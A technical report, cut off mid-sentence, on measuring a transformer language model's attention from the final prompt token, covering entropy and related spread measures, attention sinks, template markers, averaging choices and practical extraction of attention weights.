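# Comparing a language model's attention across prompts: what spread-out and concentrated attention from the final token reveal

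## What is the final token's attention, and why look at it?

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use attention to carry information from one position in a text to another. At each position, the network computes a set of weights over the text so far, which anyone with access to the model's internals can read. Researchers are especially interested in the weights at the end of a prompt, because the model computes its next word there. They compare these weights across prompts, such as the same question with and without an assigned role or a request to work step by step. The weight may fall almost entirely on a few words or spread over hundreds. This report is about what that difference means for the model's answer.

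### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then keeps updating one vector for each position in the text.

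These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which lets positions exchange information, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the running vector. Each adds its output to it, and *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026) writes the update in a form that, with the normalization steps left out, comes to

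$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

for position $t$ and layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and a later layer gets at the work of an earlier one only through it.

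Each layer's attention is computed by many heads running in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and attention weights. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. This model has 448 separate sets of attention weights at the last position, so describing "the model's attention" requires averaging over them or selecting some.

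### One head, step by step

The computation inside a head goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Take the final token, meaning the last token of the prompt, at position $n$. The head multiplies the residual stream there by a learned matrix $W_Q$ and gets a query vector $q_n$. At every position $j$ it multiplies the residual stream by two more matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and gets a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. It then compares the query with each key by a dot product, which gives one score per position:

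$$s_j = \frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The scores can be any numbers at all, so the head passes them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The result $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, $r = \sum_j a_j v_j$, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $n$.

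Hydari and Iqbal work through a prompt of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please", with vectors of two entries. The query at "please" is (1, 0), and the keys are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0).

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.5 | 0.354 | 31% | (0.1, 0.8) |
| order | 1.0 | 0.707 | 44% | (0.9, 0.2) |
| please | 0.2 | 0.141 | 25% | (0.3, 0.4) |

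The weighted average of the value vectors is about (0.502, 0.436). It is a blend of all three tokens, and this is fairly diffuse attention: the weight spreads over every position there is. Now make the query ten times as long, (10, 0), and leave everything else alone. The weights become roughly 3%, 97% and 0.3%, and the average moves to about (0.875, 0.218), which is close to the value vector of "order" by itself. That is concentrated attention. The ranking of the tokens is the same in both cases; only the size of the gaps between the scores has changed. (Researchers usually put a number on the difference with attention entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is diffuse.)

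Each position in such a model can attend only to itself and the positions before it, a rule known as causal masking. The software sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. The first token of a prompt can therefore attend only to itself, and only the last can attend to the whole prompt. Softmax also makes a head's weights for each query sum to 1, even if nothing in the prompt matches the query well. Much of that weight often goes to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a position an attention sink.

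Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine where it reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. Attention weights reflect only the first job, so the 44% on "order" shows where the head read but not what it took from there. This is one reason for the long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output.

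*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention scores depend on the residual stream at both the query's position and the key's position. A new sentence at the start of a prompt can therefore shift the final token's weights by changing the keys, the query, or both, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

### Why the last position, and what it leaves out

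After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, $h_n$, by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the tutorial's toy version, a final vector of (1.0, 0.5) gives four candidate actions of a customer-support agent the logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

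That calculation uses no other position's final vector, so earlier positions matter only insofar as they shape this one, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that, in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, in about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. Since rewording a prompt almost surely changes the final vector, it would be odd if the attention weights stayed exactly the same. A difference in weights between two prompts is therefore hardly a finding, though its size or direction could be.

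Another reason to measure the final token's attention, which Chen and colleagues mention, is that it takes little computation. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single head computes about 500,000 weights, and only 1,000 of them belong to the final token.

By the time the final token attends to an earlier position, that position may hold much more than its own word. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and the model answered "B", for 1945. They traced this answer to attention heads at the end of the prompt that attend to positions carrying a "correct answer" feature, a pattern in the residual stream that they had linked to right answers. The feature was already active on "1945" when the final token attended there. When they weakened the feature on option B and added it to the wrong options, the answer changed,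 which confirmed the mechanism. Someone who saw only the final token's weights would see attention on the right option and might conclude that the model was choosing its answer at that point, when much of the computation had happened elsewhere.

Mental arithmetic seems to work the opposite way. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little exchange between positions Llama-3-8B needs for sums like A + B + C. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over many sums that had the same token there, which removed any information about the other numbers. They let the final token attend to every position in the next two layers, then only to itself and the marker at the start of the text (an attention sink, whose removal ruined performance). The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model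 gets right. Two layers of attention from the final token to the other positions are therefore enough for this task, though this doesn't prove that the full model works the same way. An average of the final token's attention over all 32 layers would come mostly from layers in which it doesn't need to gather information about the numbers for this task.

The choice of layer can mislead in the same way. In one experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), researchers adapted a model to a task by adding trained vectors to its prompt in place of words. At the position they measured from, the attention mass on these vectors (the sum of the attention weights on them) peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 in the last layer. When the researchers blocked access to the vectors, accuracy dropped back to the unadapted model's level, so looking only at the last layer would have understated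 their importance.

### Template markers and the first generated token

In a chat model, the final token is usually part of a template rather than a word the user typed. The software wraps each message in fixed markers, and the prompt usually ends with the marker that closes the user's turn or the ones that open the model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the markers that open the model's turn carry a strong, easily readable signal of whether the content is harmful, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models among others. Template and delimiter tokens also received large shares of attention in a chat model studied for the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

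The choice of "last token" therefore matters. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few markers later. Both positions can attend to the entire instruction. At the first position, the model's internal states cluster by whether the request is harmful, and at the second by whether the model will refuse it. Harmful requests that the model accepts therefore cluster with other harmful requests at the first position but with accepted requests at the second. Without the markers, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the decision forms partly in those last few positions.

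The markers make prompts easier to compare because the same template gives every version an identical final token. Any difference in that token's query must therefore come from the context.

A second confusion is between the last prompt token and the first generated token. The model picks the first token of its answer from the logits at the last prompt position. That new token then joins the text at the next position, where it has a query of its own. Zou, Chen and Yuan (2026), in *Faster and Better Query (FBQ)*, imagine two questions about one long report, the first about who approved an expense and the second about the main findings. Both answers might begin with "the", and still the query at "the" can differ between them, because the token sits in a different context. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) avoids the ambiguity with explicit indexing: in a prompt of $P$ tokens, counted from zero,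 the starting point is position $P-1$, and generated tokens come after it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) calls the same position the "token before generating". From the internal state there, its probes could predict how much the model's answers would vary in meaning before the model had written any of them. (That is a result about the residual stream. Attention weights are a different object, and it does not carry over to them automatically.)

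The last prompt token is a better place for a controlled comparison than the tokens of the answer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that the model computes its states over the prompt from a fixed context, but its states during the answer from a context that increasingly includes its own output. Once two answers diverge, a difference in attention may simply result from the different words. At the last prompt token, sampling has also not yet introduced any randomness. Hydari and Iqbal note that with the same weights, tokens and numerical conditions, the computation gives the same result each time.

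Looking only at the final prompt token's attention gives a narrow view, because that attention feeds directly into just one token of output. If that token is "The", the attention may have little to do with the substance of the answer. The method best suits tasks in which the first output token is the answer, such as a letter, a number, or yes or no.

### Two prompts and a tempting reading

A prompting condition is one version of a prompt in an experiment that varies the prompt and keeps the model and the task fixed. For example, a model might get a question with two options, A and B, in one condition, and the same question after the sentence "Most people choose B." in another. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) makes a similar comparison. It averages the last token's attention over the heads and adds up the weights on every occurrence of "A" and of "B". In one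 biased prompt, the total for "B" was about 4.63 times the total for "A". This is consistent with the bias drawing the model towards B, but it could also happen if the biased text merely named B more often, since every mention adds to the sum.

It is easy to assume that a model has found the information it needs when the final token's attention is concentrated, and that it is still searching when the attention is diffuse. This is perhaps because people look closely at the line in a document that answers their question. The same interpretation appears in technical work. For example, Chen and colleagues introduce attention entropy as a measure of a head's "reasoning uncertainty".

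The researchers' own experiment fits this reading badly. In Qwen3-0.6B, they switched off four heads whose attention from the final token was consistently diffuse, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32 to 7. Switching off three consistently concentrated heads lowered it only to 29. This suggests that the diffuse heads mattered more to the model's performance. However, three of those four heads are in the first layer, where damage affects every later layer, and none of the random sets of heads that the researchers switched off for comparison had more than one head there. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the heads' position rather than how widely they spread their attention.

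## How is the spread of attention measured?

Chen and colleagues used a version of attention entropy to sort heads of Qwen3-0.6B into diffuse and concentrated ones. They counted a head as diffuse if its value stayed above 0.5 on all 11 of their tasks, and as concentrated if it stayed below 0.06. Other measures of spread can rank two heads in the opposite order. Choices that researchers make before they apply any formula, such as whether to keep the first token, can also reverse the order.

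### Entropy and its relatives

Take one head, and call its attention weights from the final token $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Their Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

The logarithm is natural, so the entropy is in nats, and a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one position gets all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ positions get equal weight. In Hydari and Iqbal's three-token prompt, the weights of 31%, 44% and 25% have an entropy of 1.07 nats, just under the maximum of 1.10. When the query vector is ten times as long, the entropy falls to 0.15 nats.

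Entropy in nats is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of positions, $\exp(H)$. A head that divides its weight equally among $k$ positions has an effective number of $k$. The two cases above have effective numbers of about 2.9 and 1.2.

The maximum entropy grows with the length of the prompt, which makes raw entropies from prompts of different lengths hard to compare. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by $\log n$, as do Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a study of which tokens matter when a model learns to reason. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall as the prompt gets longer even if the head attends to the same tokens in the same way. For example, if a head always divides its weight equally among the same ten tokens, its normalized entropy is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, 0.33 in one of 1,000 and 0.25 in one of 10,000.

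The same problem affects fixed cut-offs. A normalized entropy of $E$ corresponds to $n^E$ effective positions. Chen and colleagues' inputs averaged 78 tokens for the school mathematics problems and 3,760 for one set of questions about long documents, so their cut-off of 0.5 means about 9 effective positions in the first case and about 61 in the second. Reporting the raw entropy, the normalized entropy and $n$ is safest when two prompts differ in length.

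Another option is to measure how far the weights are from uniform attention, in which every position gets $1/n$. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another:

$$D = \sum_j a_j \log \frac{a_j}{1/n} = \sum_j a_j \log a_j + \log n \sum_j a_j = \log n - H$$

The last step works because the weights sum to 1. For a given $n$, the divergence from uniform attention is entropy with its sign reversed and a constant added, so a study that reports both lower entropy and higher divergence is reporting the same finding twice.

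Shannon entropy can be misleading when a head spreads some of its weight very thinly. For example, in a prompt of 1,001 tokens, head A might put half its weight on one token and spread the other half equally over the remaining 1,000, while head B spreads all its weight equally over 63 tokens. Their Shannon entropies are almost identical, even though only head A strongly favours a single token.

A measure called Rényi-2 entropy separates them:

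$$H_2 = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2$$

The sum in this formula is the chance of drawing the same position twice if you draw two positions at random, using the attention weights as probabilities. Squaring makes tiny weights contribute almost nothing, which is why *Beyond Entropy* (2026) prefers this measure, although it applies it to next-token probabilities rather than attention. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) describes the wider family of Rényi entropies. Shannon entropy has order 1, and as the order goes to infinity, the entropy comes to depend only on the largest weight. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) uses the order to control how much the attention peaks count in an image model.

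| Measure | Formula | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | $H$ | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| Normalized entropy | $H / \log n$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effective number of positions | $\exp(H)$ | 63 | 63 |
| Divergence from uniform | $\log n - H$ | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| Rényi-2 entropy | $H_2$ | 1.39 | 4.14 |
| Largest weight | $\max_j a_j$ | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| Top-10 mass | sum of the ten largest $a_j$ | 0.50 | 0.16 |
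| Positions needed for 90% of the weight | count from the largest down | 801 | 57 |

So the three measures give different but valid comparisons. A is as diffuse as B by Shannon entropy, much more concentrated than B by Rényi-2 entropy, and much more diffuse by the number of positions needed to reach 90% of the weight.

Could we work out one entropy from the other? Only within limits. *DEEPO* (2026) sets out the known inequalities, which hold for any distribution over $n$ items:

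$$H \ge H_2 \ge \log n - \log\big(1 + 2n(\log n - H)\big)$$

The lower limit for head A is about −1.7, which rules out nothing because these entropies are never negative. The lower limit is informative only when attention is nearly uniform. On a long prompt, both are worth computing.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, chose Rényi-2 entropy for a different reason. They wanted to measure how sensitive a head's weights are to changes in its scores. When the score of position $j$ rises slightly, its weight $a_j$ rises at the rate $a_j(1 - a_j)$, which is close to zero if the weight is near 0 or 1. Summed over all positions, these rates give $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$, or $1 - \exp(-H_2)$. They hypothesize that a low value means training has settled the head's pattern. This is a claim about how the model learned, and it is separate from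 the idea that a concentrated head attends to the relevant tokens.

*Deconstructing Attention* (2025) defines "concentration" as the square root of the sum of squared attention weights. For the weights from a single position, this equals $\exp(-H_2/2)$, where $H_2$ is the Rényi-2 entropy, so the two measures carry the same information.

### Top weights and labelled spans

The largest weight is the simplest measure, but it doesn't show how the rest of the attention is distributed. Top-k mass, the sum of the $k$ largest weights, covers a little more but depends on a choice of $k$ that is usually arbitrary. Li and colleagues instead count how many positions a token needs to reach 50%, 70% or 90% of its attention. They also compute entropy over only the $k$ largest weights, rescaled to sum to 1, and over only the first 256 positions.

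Restricting the calculation to the first 256 positions makes long and short texts comparable, but it would work poorly for the final token of a long prompt. If the prompt is a 3,000-token document followed by a question, the first 256 positions include the attention sink and the opening of the document but not the question.

All the measures so far stay the same if you shuffle the weights among the positions. A head with 90% of its attention on the decisive sentence of a contract can have the same entropy as one with 90% on a comma. The measures don't reflect distance either. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures distance separately from entropy, because a head in an image model may attend only to nearby patches and still spread its weight evenly over them. In text, Li and colleagues found that the tokens with the most concentrated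 attention, by normalized entropy, could draw on slightly more distant positions than the diffuse ones, because their attention went to a few important places in a long context.

Attention entropy is also different from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between the two across 97,995 tokens of generated answers. A model can be sure or unsure of the next word whether it draws on a few earlier words or many. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' description of attention entropy as "reasoning uncertainty". Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, where they present attention entropy as exploratory evidence alongside experiments that cut individual attention links.

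To find out which tokens get the attention, researchers label a span $S$, such as the instruction or the quoted document, and add up its weights:

$$m(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_j$$

This attention mass depends on which tokens get the weight, but it doesn't show how the weight is distributed within the span. A mass of 0.6 on a document could sit on one date or be spread over every word. The mass also depends on the span's length relative to the prompt. Under uniform attention, a 50-token instruction gets a mass of 0.10 in a 500-token prompt and 0.50 in a 100-token prompt. Dividing the mass by the span's share of the tokens corrects for this, so a value of 1 means the span gets as much attention as it would under uniform attention. Researchers must also decide whether an instruction's span includes the full stop after it, the line break, and the template marker that follows. These tokens sometimes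 get a lot of attention, so the choice can change the result.

Mass and entropy fit together exactly. If a span has mass $m$, then

$$H = h(m) + m H_S + (1-m) H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

where $H_S$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ are the entropies inside and outside the span, each after rescaling the weights there to sum to 1. Two prompts can thus differ in entropy because the model divides its attention differently between instruction and document, or because it reads the document more selectively. The total doesn't distinguish these cases, but the parts do.

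### With and without the first token

The most important span to separate out is often the first token, an attention sink whose weight can hide how a head distributes the rest of its attention.

Consider two heads with five positions each. One has the weights (0.90, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) and the other (0.90, 0.10, 0, 0, 0). Their entropies are about 0.46 and 0.33 nats, so both look concentrated. Now drop the first position and rescale the others to sum to 1:

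$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_1}$$

The first head's weights become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The second head's weights become (1, 0, 0, 0), with an entropy of 0. The heads looked much alike before, but their entropies are now as far apart as four tokens allow. They looked alike because, by the formula for spans with the first token as the span, $H = h(a_1) + (1 - a_1)H'$, where $H'$ is the entropy of the rescaled weights. The first term is 0.33 nats for both heads, and $H'$, in which they differ, is multiplied by only 0.1.

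The effect is large in real models. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measured attention entropy in Llama models on web text, averaging over layers, heads and positions.

| Model | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| Llama-3B | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| Llama-8B | 1.21 | 2.61 |

For the largest model, the averages correspond to about 3 and 14 effective positions. The order of the models also reverses. The smallest model has the most diffuse attention when the first token is included, and the largest does when it is excluded. Whether bigger models appear to spread their attention more widely therefore depends on whether the first token is included.

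Including the first token matters more because it contributes much less to the output than its attention weight suggests. In Llama-8B it received 71% of the attention on average but supplied only 14% of what the attention heads added to the residual stream, by a measure that also takes the value vectors into account. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone weighted attention by the size of the value vectors, the entropy was 2.30 rather than 1.21 with the first token included, but almost unchanged without it (2.58 against 2.61).

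Reporting only the rescaled entropy would still be a mistake, because it discards $a_1$, the share of attention that goes to the first token, which may be exactly what changes between two prompts. Rescaling can also magnify weights that hardly matter. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up models on long texts, describes heads whose entropy stays below 0.00001 nats. Such a head has less than a millionth of its weight outside its top position. If that position is the first token, the rescaled entropy describes only how the head divides this tiny remainder, and could easily make the head look "diffuse". A sensible report gives both $a_1$ and $H'$, and sets aside heads for which $1 - a_1$ is tiny.

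Dropping one position may not be enough either, because some models, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, have several attention sinks, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone note. They counted a token as a sink if its value vector pointed in almost the same direction as the start-of-text marker's.

### Layers, heads and the order of averaging

A model with hundreds of heads gives hundreds of entropies for one prompt. Most papers average them in some way, and the stage of the analysis at which they do this matters a great deal.

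Suppose one head puts all its weight on the word "Paris" and another puts all its weight on "1945". Each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. But if we average the weights first, each word gets 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the gap grows the more the heads' weights differ. If sixteen heads each put all their weight on a different token, averaging the weights first would give 2.77 nats.

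Researchers use the same name for both orders of calculation. Li and colleagues average the weights over all heads in one layer before taking the entropy, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same. Chen and colleagues take each head's entropy first, as does *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of safety in models that reason over several images. Results from the two groups aren't comparable. If a role prompt made the heads differ more in which tokens they attend to, while each stayed as focused as before, the first method would show more diffuse attention and the second would show no change. Calculating both takes little compute, and the difference between them indicates how much the heads vary in where they attend.

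Small processing steps can distort the measurement even more. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a paper on fairness, averages the weights over heads and then applies a second softmax, although the averages already sum to 1. With 100 tokens and all the attention on one of them, the correct entropy is 0. After the second softmax it is about 4.60 nats, while uniform attention gives the maximum of 4.61, so the two extremes differ by only about 0.01 nats.

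Entropy also depends on the layer. In all three models that Chen and colleagues examined, average entropy per layer fell sharply over the early layers, rose and declined through the middle ones, then rose again before a final drop. This pattern held across all 11 tasks, so a difference in entropy between layer 5 in one study and layer 20 in another may not come from the prompts. Li and colleagues used layer 20 for most of their analysis to keep their comparisons matched. They say they did not choose it as the best layer, and that another layer might sort the tokens differently. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the final token's entropy was most informative in the first layer.

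*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* tests picking the layer with the highest attention entropy, on the hypothesis that broad attention is a useful cue, and picking the layer with the lowest, on the hypothesis that narrow attention is. Both are reasonable to test. But with dozens of layers, two directions to test and several ways to combine heads, some version of the measure will probably differ between any two prompts, so it is best to fix these choices before looking at the results.

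### Which position to measure from

The meaning of attention entropy also depends on which token's attention is measured. Ostmeier and colleagues average it over every token in the question, the reasoning or the answer. Li and colleagues examine it for each token of the model's response. Chen and colleagues use only the final token of the input, and give three reasons for this choice.

The idea that the final position brings together everything before it to predict the next token describes the residual stream there well after the last layer. It describes attention weights less well, because earlier positions may already have done much of the computation, as they had in Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice answer.

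They also argue that attention entropy rises smoothly along a text, which would make the last value a stable summary. They cite *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of what goes wrong when a model reads the parts of a long context separately. The curve in that paper is for Llama-3.1-8B on passages from books and is averaged over all layers and heads. Such an average can be smooth even if the curves for individual heads aren't.

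Xu and colleagues plotted the entropy of each head separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Some heads stayed near zero throughout the text, while others fluctuated substantially. The same head could stay near zero on one text and fluctuate on another. They worked partly with compressed attention weights, in which a few summary values represent each stretch of text, so the exact figures may not carry over to single tokens. The final token's entropy may well be a stable summary for the average head, but it may not be for a particular head, so a careful study would check whether the result holds a few tokens earlier.

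If entropy rises steadily along a text, its value at the end partly reflects the text's length.

The third reason, that a single position is cheap to measure, plainly holds.

### Getting the weights out of a model

Most researchers run open models with Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the library returns attention weights only if the user sets `output_attentions=True`. This setting often isn't enough because of how modern software computes attention.

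Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes several interchangeable implementations of attention. The basic one, called "eager", builds the full table of weights in memory, with a row for every position that attends and a column for every position it attends to. This is slow and takes a lot of memory on long texts. Faster programs such as FlashAttention-2 split the work into small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. For each block, the program computes the scores, adds the weighted value vectors to a running total, and discards the scores. It rescales the total as it goes, so the head's output matches, up to rounding, what one softmax over the whole row would give. Because the program never builds the full table, it can't return the attention weights.

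The library uses one of these optimized versions by default, so the user normally has to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` to get the weights. Without this setting, some releases of the library have returned a list of empty entries.

For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 448 heads, the full table for a 10,000-token prompt contains about 45 billion weights, or 90 gigabytes at two bytes each. The final token's rows take only about 9 megabytes. To avoid storing the full table, the user can run every token except the last with a fast implementation, keep the keys and values, and then run the last token alone with the eager implementation. The library allows this switch without reloading the model.

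The weights themselves may also be wrong, so they are worth checking. SemanticDiff's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, a record of a change to the library, describes the correction of a causal masking error that arose when users requested attention weights. Developers applied the correction to Llama models and to several others that had copied the same code, including Gemma and OLMo, and added tests that the default and eager implementations agree. A missing mask is easy to spot in the first row of the table, where the first token appears to attend to later ones. It is much harder to spot in the final token's row, which has no later positions to mask. That row would look normal, but from the second layer on, its weights would be computed from residual streams that wrongly included information from later tokens.

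Outsiders cannot take these measurements on closed models, because the companies' servers return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. Zhang and colleagues left closed models out because their experiments required modifying the attention layers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) covers closed models, but it uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is a different quantity from the spread of attention. Almost all published comparisons of final-token attention therefore use models with public weights, many of them small, or come from companies studying their own models.

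## What concentrates or spreads attention whatever the prompt says?

Attention sinks and a token's position in the prompt can make the final token's attention more concentrated or diffuse, regardless of what the prompt means. Longer prompts also spread the weights more thinly, and several recent designs change what an attention weight represents. Any of these can make two prompts differ in entropy even when the model uses their content in the same way.

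### The first token as a sink

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how attention sinks got their name. Xiao and colleagues wanted to run language models on endless text, so they stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens. The models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them, even though those tokens carried almost no meaning.

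Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common this is. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 0.3 of its attention, averaged over the positions in a short text. The table gives the share of heads with a sink.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
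| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most heads have a sink even when the text is gibberish, so the sink can't depend on the text's meaning. In three of the models, the sink disappears when every token is the same. Those models encode only the distance between positions, so identical tokens end up with identical vectors and the first token can't be distinguished from the rest. Training a model for chat changes the sink little, and LLaMA3-8B stays at 99%.

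With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads that qualify as sinks grows with model size. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 46% of heads passed this threshold in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu and colleagues saw this trend in only one model family, perhaps because nearly every head in the Llama models already passes the lower threshold of 0.3.

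The threshold may explain another disagreement. Gu and colleagues report that the kind of text hardly affects the sink, whereas Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, found that the first token's share of attention was highest for short texts and lowest for code. A head whose first-token share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 still counts as a sink under Gu and colleagues' threshold, but its entropy changes a lot. It is safer to assume that format affects the sink.

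Attention sinks develop during training. In small Llama-style models that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. With a smaller learning rate, they appeared later and were weaker. They did not appear when there was too little training data.

The start-of-text marker can strongly affect how concentrated attention is. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first place. In these models, 91% of heads had a sink when the marker was present, but almost none did when it was removed, and prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker put the sink on whatever token came first. So if a software setting adds the marker to one prompt but not another, the difference in attention between them may come mostly from the marker.

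### How a head rests

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. The head adds little if most of its weight goes to a position with a very small value vector. If the first token's value vector were zero, a head with 95% of its weight there would add only 5% of what it would add with all its weight on the other tokens in the same proportions. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than average. Its keys are also short, but they get high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

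Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works like an if-else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it; otherwise it attends to the start-of-text marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large update in the first case and almost none in the second. Its entropy is low in both cases, so entropy alone can't distinguish them.

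To test whether heads need such a place to put attention, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key and none still had one on the first token, while the loss stayed about the same. They then replaced softmax with a function that computes each weight separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to below 1%. When they kept the new function but rescaled the weights to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. This is good evidence that the fixed sum helps cause sinks, at least in models of up to a billion parameters.

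Softmax may not be the whole cause of the first-token sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention, although the quantity it measures is only analogous to an attention weight. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in blanks throughout a text and let every position attend in both directions. These models use softmax but have no fixed sink. The positions that receive the most attention are usually punctuation and other structural tokens, and they change between layers and between steps of filling in the text.

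Barbero and colleagues argue that training leaves so many heads attending mostly to the first token because these sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and too much averaging makes the vectors at different positions too alike to be useful. Heads that attend mostly to the first token slow this mixing. The researchers changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and ran Gemma 7B with and without the start-of-text marker. The change spread much further through the other positions without the marker. However, removing the marker can damage a model in general, as it did in their own small models, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

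Their stronger evidence comes from training. Longer texts should cause more mixing, so models trained on them should have more sinks. The researchers trained several small models on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token pieces and much more common in those trained on longer ones. This account is compatible with the one about the fixed sum, which explains why a resting head must still put its weight somewhere, while over-mixing explains why resting is useful.

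### Early and late positions

Causal masking favours early tokens even when every head spreads its attention as evenly as it can. Take a prompt of four tokens and a model with two layers of uniform attention and no residual connections. In the second layer, the final token takes a quarter of its new vector from each position. But the first layer has already mixed those positions: the second is half made up of the first token, the third is one-third and the fourth is one-quarter. The first token's total share is therefore

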